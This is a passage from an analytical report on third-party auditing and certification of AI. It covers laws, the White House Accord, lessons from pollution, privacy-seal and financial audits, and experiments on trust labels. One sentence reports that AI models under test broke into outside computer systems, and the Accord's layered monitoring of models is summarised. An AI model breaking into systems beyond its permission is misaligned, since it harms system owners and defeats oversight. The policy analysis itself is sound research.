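The AI Act makes it harder for a vendor to try one notified body after another until it finds a lenient one. The vendor must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, and notified bodies must tell each other when they refuse, suspend or withdraw approval of a vendor's quality system.

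Nothing comparable binds the whole market for ISO certificates. Accreditation bodies can hold a certifier to ISO/IEC 42006, but a certifier can also sell certificates without accreditation. To a job applicant or a purchasing manager, an unaccredited certificate may look much the same as an accredited one. Neither kind creates a legal presumption that the vendor complies with the AI Act.

### Licensing the auditors

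Even if companies choose and pay their auditors, a government can control which auditors they may choose from. Three US states passed measures on auditors in 2026, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on some of them. Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits. The California and Virginia measures concern the auditors, which recent bills call independent verification organisations.

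California has gone further than Virginia. According to the Transparency Coalition, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. A companion measure, SB 813, has the state's Government Operations Agency bring together working groups to set standards and procedures for verification organisations. SB 813 was much bolder when Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, because certification by an approved private body would have helped developers defend themselves against lawsuits over harm.

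A registry lets the public see which auditors are in business and lets the state remove them from the list, but a licence should mean that the holder has passed some test of competence. California can't move from a registry to a licence until its working groups agree on what an auditor should know. Depending on how the state defines an audit, the ban on unregistered auditing could also apply to university researchers who test hiring software from the outside.

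Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology and science to study licensing and recommend a law. The state has not licensed anyone. The Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027 if all goes well.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a federal discussion draft dated 2 June 2026, puts transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection together in one subtitle on frontier AI. It circulated with blanks for the bill's date and committee. Its prospects looked poor by 30 September 2026, when Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that Congress was at an impasse and that President Trump still opposed federal legislation.

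Britain chose to build a profession before regulating it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Third-party firms made up a fairly small part of that market. The department hoped it would reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI came down, which would take growth of about 30% a year. It planned to bring professional bodies together to write a voluntary code of ethics and describe the skills required, and to work towards certifying or registering individual practitioners. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

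The government that made these plans has since left office. The official website now labels the roadmap as dating from "the 2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government", a routine notice for a former government's papers. The label neither withdraws the roadmap nor commits the new ministers to it, and the roadmap never had the force of law.

All of these schemes have to define what a competent AI auditor can do, and the science is not settled. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, acknowledges that it is still notoriously hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that experts agree little on which risks matter most. Licensing auditors early could lock in today's methods, but a state that waits for agreement will leave the market open to anyone in the meantime. California's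 approach, a registry alongside slower discussions on standards, seems a reasonable compromise.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It followed several incidents in which AI models under test had broken into outside computer systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it calls for:

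1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

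The layers resemble internal control at banks and other large companies, and the division of labour is sensible. The Accord is weaker on the five questions. The company hires its own auditor, and none of the four layers specifies what the auditor may see or requires anyone to publish the findings. A bad finding goes to a committee of the company's own directors, and no outside body has to be told. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that it is not legally binding and names no auditors.

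The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

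That order is awkward because the auditors could arrive a month before the companies have settled the minimum standards to audit against. This may do no harm if the auditors spend January planning or helping to make the standards testable, although an auditor who helps to write the standards would then be auditing partly their own work. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could meet every deadline in the list without any auditor reaching a conclusion.

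The best-argued complaint about the Accord came from Avani Desai, who has a stake in the answer. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article, Desai (2026) objects that the Accord calls for independent assessment without defining who is qualified to do it, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, tests controls it helped to design and issues a favourable report, which customers then take as approval of the whole system. Desai's proposed remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work starts, outside review of the assessors' quality and, where appropriate, accreditation.

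Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. A rule that favoured accredited firms would bring Schellman business, perhaps at the expense of research groups that know more about how frontier models behave, which is a reason for caution about the remedies. This conflict of interest does not weaken the objection, since anyone can check whether the Accord defines independence. Desai also concedes that training in assurance does not automatically qualify someone to judge every part of an AI system, and that an expensive process would shut out smaller developers.

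Supporters of the Accord have replied only indirectly. Duball reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters the Accord was "a start" and would not be the only thing the companies ever did. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the same phrase, while the Trump adviser David Sacks credited the companies with accepting responsibility for safety. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they could still define independence. The Accord also leaves room for later laws. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the Accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves questions open.

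Describing the one-page document as only a start is a fair defence of leaving out technical test methods, which are still changing, but a weaker defence of leaving out conflicts of interest. Illinois dealt with the most obvious conflicts in two sentences, and the document had room to do the same. If the companies settle the rules in their own meetings, they will be deciding who is independent enough to audit them.

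Trump offered a different argument, that the models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to get into them. That could justify relying on the companies' own staff, but it is hard to reconcile with an agreement whose third layer is an outside auditor. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg said the layers of auditing were meant to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Trump's argument does little to serve that purpose, and people will have little basis for such confidence if they don't know who the auditors are and can't read their findings.

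### Credentials and commercial certificates

Individuals can also earn a professional title. Since 2024, the IAPP has offered its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional credential to anyone who passes an exam on AI, the relevant law and risk management. ISACA, an association of information technology auditors, followed in 2025 with Advanced in AI Audit, which is open only to people who already hold a recognised audit or accounting qualification. Candidates or their employers pay the fees, and holders must keep up their training. The associations can revoke a credential for misconduct, but the holder could keep working, unlike a doctor who loses a licence.

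Passing an exam shows that someone knows the material, but it doesn't give them the right to see a vendor's data or protect them from an employer who dislikes their findings. The rejected applicant is better off if the ethics officer has a credential than if the officer doesn't know the material, but she can't tell from the credential whether anyone listened to the officer.

A new commercial certificate is aimed at companies that sell AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a company that develops standards and insurance for AI agents, announced a joint offering in 2026. Desai describes it as pairing a SOC 2 examination with certification against a standard called AIUC-1. In a SOC 2 report, an established type of report, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security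 and privacy. AIUC-1 adds quarterly technical tests of the agents.

Quarterly testing is an improvement on a yearly visit because a vendor may replace the underlying model several times a year. Otherwise, the offering follows the usual commercial pattern, in which the vendor appoints and pays the auditor. SOC 2 reports normally go to customers and other business partners who agree to keep them confidential, so the employer that bought the screening software might read one, but the rejected applicant would not.

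### Officials inside the organisation

In March 2024, the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued a memorandum requiring each agency to appoint a chief AI officer. The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but kept the post. The head of each agency appoints the officer, and taxpayers fund the post.

The 2025 memorandum requires agencies to test high-impact AI, such as systems that influence who gets a government benefit, before using it. They must also assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal, and they must stop using a system that doesn't meet these requirements. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, a power that most corporate ethics officers lack. The officer must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget, and the agency must publish a summary. Agencies also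 publish yearly lists of how they use AI, with exceptions for national security and some other matters.

The same officers are supposed to promote AI. When the White House issued the 2025 memorandum, it called them "change agents and AI advocates". An officer whose success depends on getting more AI into use will find it harder to insist on stopping a system, and the same officer can grant waivers. The officer does have the advantage of knowing the agency's systems well and taking part in decisions early. But few members of the public would call this arrangement independent, and the memorandum does not describe it that way.

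Private companies can decide how much power to give their internal reviewers, with a partial exception in Illinois. From January 2027, SB 315 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff whose job is to handle critical safety incidents for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the Act to the authorities or a manager. Large developers must also set up an anonymous channel for such reports, send the person reporting a monthly update, and share the reports with directors every quarter, leaving out any director accused in the report. The law does not cover an ethics officer at an ordinary employer who objects to a piece of hiring software.

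## Why an intermediary could raise trust, and what older trades show

Auditors and certifiers were checking company accounts, factory emissions, websites and vote counts long before they checked AI. Researchers have studied these older trades closely, often with better data than AI audits yet provide. Their findings help show when an intermediary's approval is a good reason to trust something, and when people may believe that approval without good reason.

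### An audit as a signal

Economists treat an audit as a signal, meaning evidence that is more likely to appear when one thing is true than when another is. Suppose that 60% of the screening products on the market are sound, by some agreed standard, and that a rejected applicant knows nothing more about the one that scored her. She should be 60% confident that it is sound. Then it is examined by a fairly strict auditor who passes 95% of sound products and 40% of unsound ones.

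Out of 1,000 products, this auditor would pass 570 of the 600 sound ones and 160 of the 400 unsound ones. The chance that a product with a pass is sound is therefore:

570 ÷ (570 + 160) = 0.78

A pass should raise her confidence from 60% to 78%. The auditor would fail 270 products, of which 30 are sound, so a fail should cut her confidence to 11%. Both revisions follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

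A laxer auditor passes sound products at the same rate but also passes 90% of the unsound ones.

| | Strict auditor | Lax auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Sound products passed | 570 of 600 | 570 of 600 |
| Unsound products passed | 160 of 400 | 360 of 400 |
| Confidence after a pass | 78% | 61% |
| Confidence after a fail | 11% | 43% |

A pass from the lax auditor raises the applicant's confidence by only one percentage point, even though this auditor rarely fails a sound product. A pass is useful only if the auditor is willing to fail bad products, and the applicant never sees whether it is.

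If the two auditors share the market equally and she can't tell them apart, she should be 69% confident that any product that passes is sound. That is about nine points too low for products that passed the strict auditor and seven too high for those that passed the lax one. More facts about the product's certificate won't help her, because she needs to know about the auditor. An unsound product has a 90% chance of passing with the lax auditor and a 40% chance with the strict one, and the certificate looks the same to the public either way, so the vendor will probably hire the lax auditor.

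If people start with the right level of confidence and revise it correctly, audits shift trust from bad products to good ones without changing the average. The strict auditor passes 73% of products and fails 27%, and 73% of 78 plus 27% of 11 is 60, the starting average. A rise in average trust is justified only if people were too suspicious beforehand or the audits led vendors to improve their products. Average trust can also rise without justification if vendors publish their passes and keep quiet about their failures.

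### When the audited company pays

Critics of laws that let companies choose their own auditors predict that the auditors will be lenient with the companies that hire them. The best test of that prediction comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court in 1996 ordered plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit.

The auditors were supposed to visit each plant three times a year, measure the pollutants in its smoke and wastewater, and report to the state regulator. No auditor could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify any who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

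Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
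3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates in boiler smoke, but repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' invented numbers tended to fall just below the limit. They reported 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while the repeat readings found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

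The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up their wastewater. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, and capping a few extreme readings reduces the average fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

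These figures fit the signal calculation, assuming roughly that auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit. Under the old system, 56% of readings were truly within the limit, and a pass raised the chance that a reading was within it to about 66%. Under the new system, a pass raised that chance from about 62% to about 92%.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so the trial can't show whether changing who pays would have been enough. They doubt that it would. A plant could get round a fixed fee by paying the auditor on the side, and an auditor who expects spot checks but needs the plant to rehire them still has a reason to be lenient. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, since the pollution auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began.

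Gujarat also had an active regulator. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten, so a bad report could have serious consequences for a plant. The trial is strong evidence that better incentives make an auditor's reports more deserving of trust. It doesn't show whether the public would notice, because nobody asked the people living near the plants what they thought.

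*Outsider Oversight* collects studies that found similar problems in other trades. Car owners are less likely to go back to an emissions testing station that has failed their car. Financial auditors do worse work for clients who seem willing to buy other services from them later. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories, inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. The evidence that rotating auditors fixes this last problem is mixed, because a newcomer has to spend time learning how the client works.

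### Who wants a seal

Even an honest certifier can end up with bad customers. A seller with a good reputation gains little from a seal, while a dubious one may gain a lot, so a seal that is easy to get will attract dubious sellers. Economists call this adverse selection.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this on TRUSTe, then the best-known seller of privacy seals for websites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave a fresh email address to each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed each download on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware. Among about half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of those without one.

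Edelman shows that a seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal failed that condition, since about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had it, compared with about 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal.

TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. It charged up to $7,999 a year and earned no fee from applicants it refused. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change anything as a result.

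There are two fair objections to the study. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as the paper discloses. More seriously, TRUSTe certified privacy practices, so a site could follow its rules and still send customers excessive email. Edelman answers that visitors took the seal as a general mark of good conduct. That is a good answer if the question is whether people's trust was well placed, but not if it is whether TRUSTe did its stated job. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to make changes first. Both claims could be true even if the certified sites were worse than average.

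TRUSTe also had trouble doing its stated job. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later alleged that between 2006 and 2013 the company skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it had promised. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved after a public comment period, required TRUSTe to pay $200,000. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

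A rival seal, BBBOnLine's, was harder to get because applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and satisfy three dozen rules. Only 3 of the 287 certified sites in Edelman's sample (1%) were untrustworthy. That is too few to rule out luck, and among sites with sign-up forms or downloads the comparison pointed the other way, though that result wasn't reliable either. The business outcome is more instructive. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 privacy certificates, and then closed the scheme to newcomers, while TRUSTe continued.

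If people learned which seals were worthless, companies would stop paying for them. Edelman suggests that some visitors learn slowly, so later members benefit from the reputation of a seal's respectable early members. This fits the timing at TRUSTe, where none of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 were, if their later conduct reflects how they behaved at the time. Hundreds of firms kept renewing, which suggests that they thought the seal brought in customers, but renewals don't measure what visitors believed. Measuring that takes an experiment like those researchers have since run with labels on AI products.

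### How people judge an audit

After many US elections, officials recount a sample of ballots and compare the totals with the original count. Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023), in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, found that the number of errors in an audit hardly mattered to people, although it would matter most if they treated the audit as a signal in the textbook way.

In one experiment in a survey of 2,000 Americans, some people read only that a Democrat had won a presidential election, while others also read that an audit had confirmed the result. News of the audit made no measurable difference. Adding that the audit had found a discrepancy of 0.02% or 1% made people slightly more confident that the right candidate had won, and the two figures had nearly the same effect. Perhaps a number made the audit sound more real. Neither figure changed people's views on whether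 the election was accurate and secure.

In the other experiment, people compared descriptions of two counties and chose the one whose result they thought was more reliable. The descriptions varied in six ways. People were most likely to choose a county that published its audit results and least likely to choose one that withheld them. They also preferred audits that covered 10% of ballots to those that covered 1%, and audits by an outside contractor to audits by officials. Whether the audit found 0, 10 or 100 discrepancies had no consistent effect. A later version of the study, *Trust in the Count* by Loffredo, Jaffe and colleagues, also concludes that how officials carry out an audit matters more than what it finds.

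This is more reasonable than it may seem. Respondents knew little about audits, and about half said they had no idea how many states carried them out. Someone who doesn't know how many errors are normal can't judge whether 10 discrepancies is a lot, but can tell whether officials published the results. Publication and a large sample are also reasonable signs of a careful audit. The discrepancies invented for the study were small, and none of the audits described overturned a result, so the study doesn't show that people would ignore a serious failure.

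The preference for outside contractors is more worrying. Republicans and independents held it, while Democrats trusted contractors less. Jaffe and colleagues trace the split to Arizona and Wisconsin, where Republican politicians hired outsiders to review the 2020 presidential vote and Democrats attacked the reviews as partisan. An outside contractor isn't necessarily impartial, and people's opinion of an outside auditor evidently depends on who they think chose it.

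In this case, at least, more trust would have been warranted. Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count*, compiled audit results from that year and found that the count was accurate. Yet only 13% of Republicans in the 2023 survey thought that fewer than 1% of ballots are usually miscounted, and most Republicans thought that more than 5% are.

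Explaining how an audit works seems to raise trust. In the autumn of 2024, researchers showed more than 6,000 Americans either a graphic about a real election audit or one about recycling. According to The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence initial findings*, the graphic that explained the audit's steps raised confidence most, and the one about the results raised it least, though still measurably. The Elections Group offers officials templates for such graphics, so it has an interest in the findings, but academics from several universities did the research.

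Some of the same academics tested a video in which Stephen Richer, then an election official in Maricopa County, Arizona, explained the county's safeguards. Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues (2026), in *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments Designed to Build Trust*, report that it raised confidence in Maricopa's count by about 0.27 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The effect was the same whether people saw a television interview or a public service advertisement with nearly the same script. Trust in state and national elections barely changed with either version, and the 2024 graphics also left trust in other places' elections unchanged. Similarly, an audit of one company's screening software might reassure people about that software but do little for their trust in AI generally. Warranted trust should be limited in this way, since the auditor examined only one product,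 but this suggests that a few audits won't win the public over.

### Arthur Andersen and the reforms after Enron

Defenders of paid auditors reasonably argue that an auditor with many clients relies on its reputation to win business from all of them, so it would be foolish to risk that reputation for one. But Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, took that risk with the energy company Enron, selling it consulting services while also auditing it. *Outsider Oversight* reports the widely held view that the consulting fees, and the fear of losing such a lucrative client, contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion.

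Enron collapsed in December 2001, and in January its auditor, Andersen, admitted that Andersen staff had shredded Enron documents. If investors cared about the auditor's reputation, shares in Andersen's other clients should have fallen. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, found that they did. Those companies lost about 2% of their value in three days, and clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron, lost about 4%, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies’ market value* (2002).

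Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, point out that oil prices fell sharply in the same days, and that Andersen's clients, especially those in Houston, were in a different mix of industries from its rivals' clients. Once they account for this, little of the reputation effect remains. *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment* finds that clients did lose value when prosecutors indicted the firm on 14 March 2002, and lost more where their fees gave Andersen a stronger reason to please them. It is therefore still uncertain how much Andersen's damaged reputation hurt its clients' share prices before the indictment. These investors were professionals with money at stake, reading about one of the biggest business scandals in American history, and job applicants are unlikely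 to watch the reputations of AI auditors more closely than they watched Andersen's.

A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm was left. Auditors fear losing their licence, but Andersen's case shows the drawbacks of relying on that threat. The penalty came after investors had lost their money, thousands of employees who had never worked on Enron lost their jobs, and large companies were left with four big auditors to choose from instead of five. A regulator might hesitate to impose such a penalty again.

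The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 added a less drastic form of discipline by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work and can fine them or bar them from the trade. The act also restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of each audit to rotate. Companies still choose and pay their auditors.

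Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after the inspections began. Public oversight reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year, so the study could separate its effect from that of other events. The price reaction is a better measure of trust than a poll because it reflects how much weight investors put on the numbers when they traded. It also isn't just a measure of optimism, since investors who believe a company's accounts will sell on bad news as readily as they buy on good.

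There is some evidence that the audits had also improved, which matters because trust can grow for no good reason. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study finding that auditors the board could inspect did higher-quality work than those it couldn't, who mostly audited foreign companies. Of all the older trades, auditing comes closest to a case where inspecting auditors improved their work and made people believe them more.

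### Institutions and rituals

*Production of Trust* (1986), by the sociologist Lynne Zucker, offers a broader explanation of why intermediaries might work. It examines how Americans came to do business with strangers between 1840 and 1920. Earlier, they had mostly trusted people they had dealt with before or who shared their background. As mass migration and the growth of large firms made both harder to rely on, Americans came to rely on formal institutions such as professional licences, trade associations, regulation, and intermediaries like the escrow agent, who holds a buyer's money until the seller delivers. A patient can trust an unfamiliar doctor because of the licence, without knowing anything about the examination behind it.

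On Zucker's account, the applicant doesn't need to assess her auditor if everyone comes to take the meaning of "certified AI auditor" for granted. But Americans took decades to build the institutions that support this kind of trust, and people can also take a worthless certification for granted.

Susan Shapiro was more doubtful. In *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987), she observed that people who can't watch those who act for them appoint guardians, such as auditors, regulators and insurers. Outsiders can't easily check the guardians' work either, so the guardians also have opportunities to cheat. When one fails, society tends to appoint another to watch the first, and so ends up trusting more strangers than before. The accounting board created after Enron fits this description. The extra layer may still be useful, because the board examines a few audit firms on behalf of millions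 of investors, which is far easier than having each investor examine every company.

Audits spread through British hospitals, universities and local government in the 1980s and 1990s, with little evidence that they worked. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power argued that auditors often check an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself, because a system leaves paperwork that good teaching or nursing may not. Organisations learn to produce the paperwork, and the audit becomes a ritual that comforts everybody. When something goes badly wrong, people call for more audits. Certificates for how a company manages its AI are open to the same criticism.

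The ordinary auditors in Gujarat closely fit Power's description of auditing as ritual. They filed reports in the required format, with numbers just under the limit, and the regulator barely read them. But some of the same firms took honest readings at other plants that year because the rules there were different.

That is the reply that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three co-authors make in *Outsider Oversight*, which compares audit systems in finance, health care, food, transport and other fields. Audits are so varied, they argue, that it makes little sense to ask whether auditing works. The results depend on a handful of design choices:

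- how someone decides what to audit, and how precisely they define the task
- who selects and pays the auditor
- what the auditor may see, and what protects the auditor from retaliation
- what training and standards auditors must meet
- what has to happen after the report

They conclude that a third-party audit may be no different in practice from a company auditing itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope, controls access and can ignore the findings.

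AI auditing differs most from the older trades in access. Every older system surveyed gave auditors some way to see confidential material, whereas outsiders who test AI products often have to work without it and at some legal risk. Formal access may not be enough, either. A study of labour audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found that they missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews in advance. Patients at 205 English hospitals noticed cleaner wards around the time of inspections, which suggests that inspectors see hospitals at their best.

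For AI, *Outsider Oversight* recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditors, or that a central fund pay them. It also recommends an oversight board modelled on the one for accountants, and proposes a national system for reporting harm so that complaints can guide auditors to the worst products. The case for these proposals is good, but it rests on studies of accountants, factories and cars, and most of those studies measured the quality of audits, not public opinion of them. Enacting the proposals would also be politically difficult. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors, and the recent AI laws have not done so either.

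### What carries over to AI

The lessons about money should apply to AI audits almost unchanged. A vendor of screening software has the same reasons to prefer a lenient auditor as a textile plant in Gujarat, and the same reasons to buy an easily obtained seal as a website that sends junk mail. Spot checks could be easier with software than they were in Gujarat, where engineers had to return to a chimney whose smoke might have changed since the auditor's visit. A second AI auditor can run the same invented applications through a saved copy of the version the first auditor tested, and any large difference in the results would need explaining. Yet none of the audit laws in New York City, the EU and Illinois requires anyone to repeat a sample of the auditors' tests.

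Saved copies matter because the product keeps changing. Accounts for 2025 stay the same after the auditor signs them, but a vendor may update its software every few weeks. Suppose that each update has a 10% chance of making a sound product unsound and never repairs an unsound one. If a pass from the strict auditor justified 78% confidence that the product was sound on the day of the audit, it justifies only 51% after four updates. The audit is still useful to the applicant, since confidence in an unaudited product would have dropped from 60% to 39%, but if she goes by the date on a yearly certificate, she will be much too confident. Auditors can reduce the problem by retesting after each major update, but somebody has to pay for the extra tests.

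The lack of agreed criteria is a harder problem. All the calculations above assume that a product is either sound or unsound and that someone could eventually tell which. In Gujarat, the limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two teams with the same equipment could check whether a plant exceeded it. There is no such number for fair hiring software. Honest auditors could reach different verdicts on the same product because one tested selection rates, another validity and another the treatment of carers.

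A vendor can therefore shop for a favourable test as well as a lenient auditor. Spot checks would catch an auditor who invented the numbers but not one who chose a flattering measure and reported it accurately. Legislators could remove much of that choice by specifying the test, as New York City did with impact ratios. Auditors' results would then be comparable, but every vendor would know which number its system had to do well on.

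## Experiments with audits and certification labels

The older trades provide good evidence on whether an approval was reliable, but less on whether ordinary people believed it. Experiments can test that belief directly. Researchers randomly split people into two groups, describe the same AI product to both, show a certification label to only one, and compare how much each group trusts the product. A difference too large to be chance can be attributed to the label.

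### Labels that raised trust

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 Swiss respondents about six uses of AI. Three had high stakes (hiring, loan approval and medical diagnosis) and three had low stakes (music recommendations, route planning and price comparison). Respondents rated their trust in the AI and their willingness to use it before and after seeing a label. Both ratings rose in high-stakes and low-stakes uses, and rose more where the stakes were high. People who rate a product before and after seeing a label can guess what the researchers hope to find, which is a weakness of this design.

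The label was the Swiss Digital Initiative's Digital Trust Label, a real label for digital services in general. Of its 35 criteria, 20 concern security and data protection, nine concern reliability and six concern fair treatment of users. Scharowski and colleagues concluded from the interviews that labels can ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about how well the AI performs. Interviewees also said that "fairness" on a label could mean different things. Most of this label's criteria would not help the rejected applicant, whose complaint is about fairness.

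*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger design, comparing separate groups in three studies. Participants imagined applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional system that decides who gets an interview. Some saw a label for trustworthy AI with a short explanation, and others saw no label. They then rated MyJob's competence, its goodwill and integrity, and their intention to use such a system on seven-point scales. The second study added a more detailed label listing seven requirements from an EU expert group. The third used the detailed label and gave some people a low-stakes music recommender instead of MyJob.

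| Study | Label | Rise in trust in competence | Rise in trust in goodwill and integrity | Rise in intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (128 people) | Simple | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| 2 (232 people) | Simple | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.21 |
| 2 (232 people) | Detailed | 2.63 | 1.97 | 2.46 |
| 3 (846 people) | Detailed | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The third study deserves the most weight because its participants roughly matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. The first two recruited mostly young graduates living in Germany, through social media and direct messages. The same simple label on the same fictional system had twice the effect in the second study as in the first, although the participants were similar, and the paper doesn't explain why. The direction of these results is therefore more reliable than their size.

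The label raised ratings of MyJob's goodwill about as much as ratings of its competence. The increase in goodwill ratings is hard to justify, because the questions included whether MyJob "cares about my well-being", which an audit can hardly show. People seem to have taken the label as a general sign of good character, much as website visitors did with TRUSTe's privacy seal.

In the third study by de Almeida and colleagues, the label worked equally well whether the stakes were high (hiring) or low (music), but Scharowski and colleagues found a larger effect when the stakes were high. This may be because the Swiss respondents could compare serious and trivial uses, whereas each British participant saw only one kind. A real applicant also sees only one, so the British result is probably the better guide to how she would react.

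### What happens to unlabelled systems

A label on one product may reduce trust in its rivals. In the third study, which tested this, each participant rated either MyJob and MyUni, which screens applications for university degrees, or the music recommender and a similar one for television series. One group saw the label only on MyJob or the music recommender, and the other group saw no label.

People who saw a label rated the competence of the unlabelled system at 3.92, compared with 4.21 in the other group. Their intention to use it was also about 0.3 points lower. Their ratings of its goodwill and integrity were lower too, but the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

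The design made the missing label hard to overlook. All participants, including the group that never saw a label, read that some AI systems have a certification label, and every unlabelled system came with a sentence saying it had not received one. The difference of 0.3 points therefore comes from seeing a certified rival rather than from learning that certificates exist, which is why De Almeida and colleagues chose this wording. Outside the experiment, vendors don't advertise that their software lacks a certificate, and an applicant who sees no label may not think about it. The wording could also have inflated the label's main effect, since the comparison was with a system that openly lacked a certificate.

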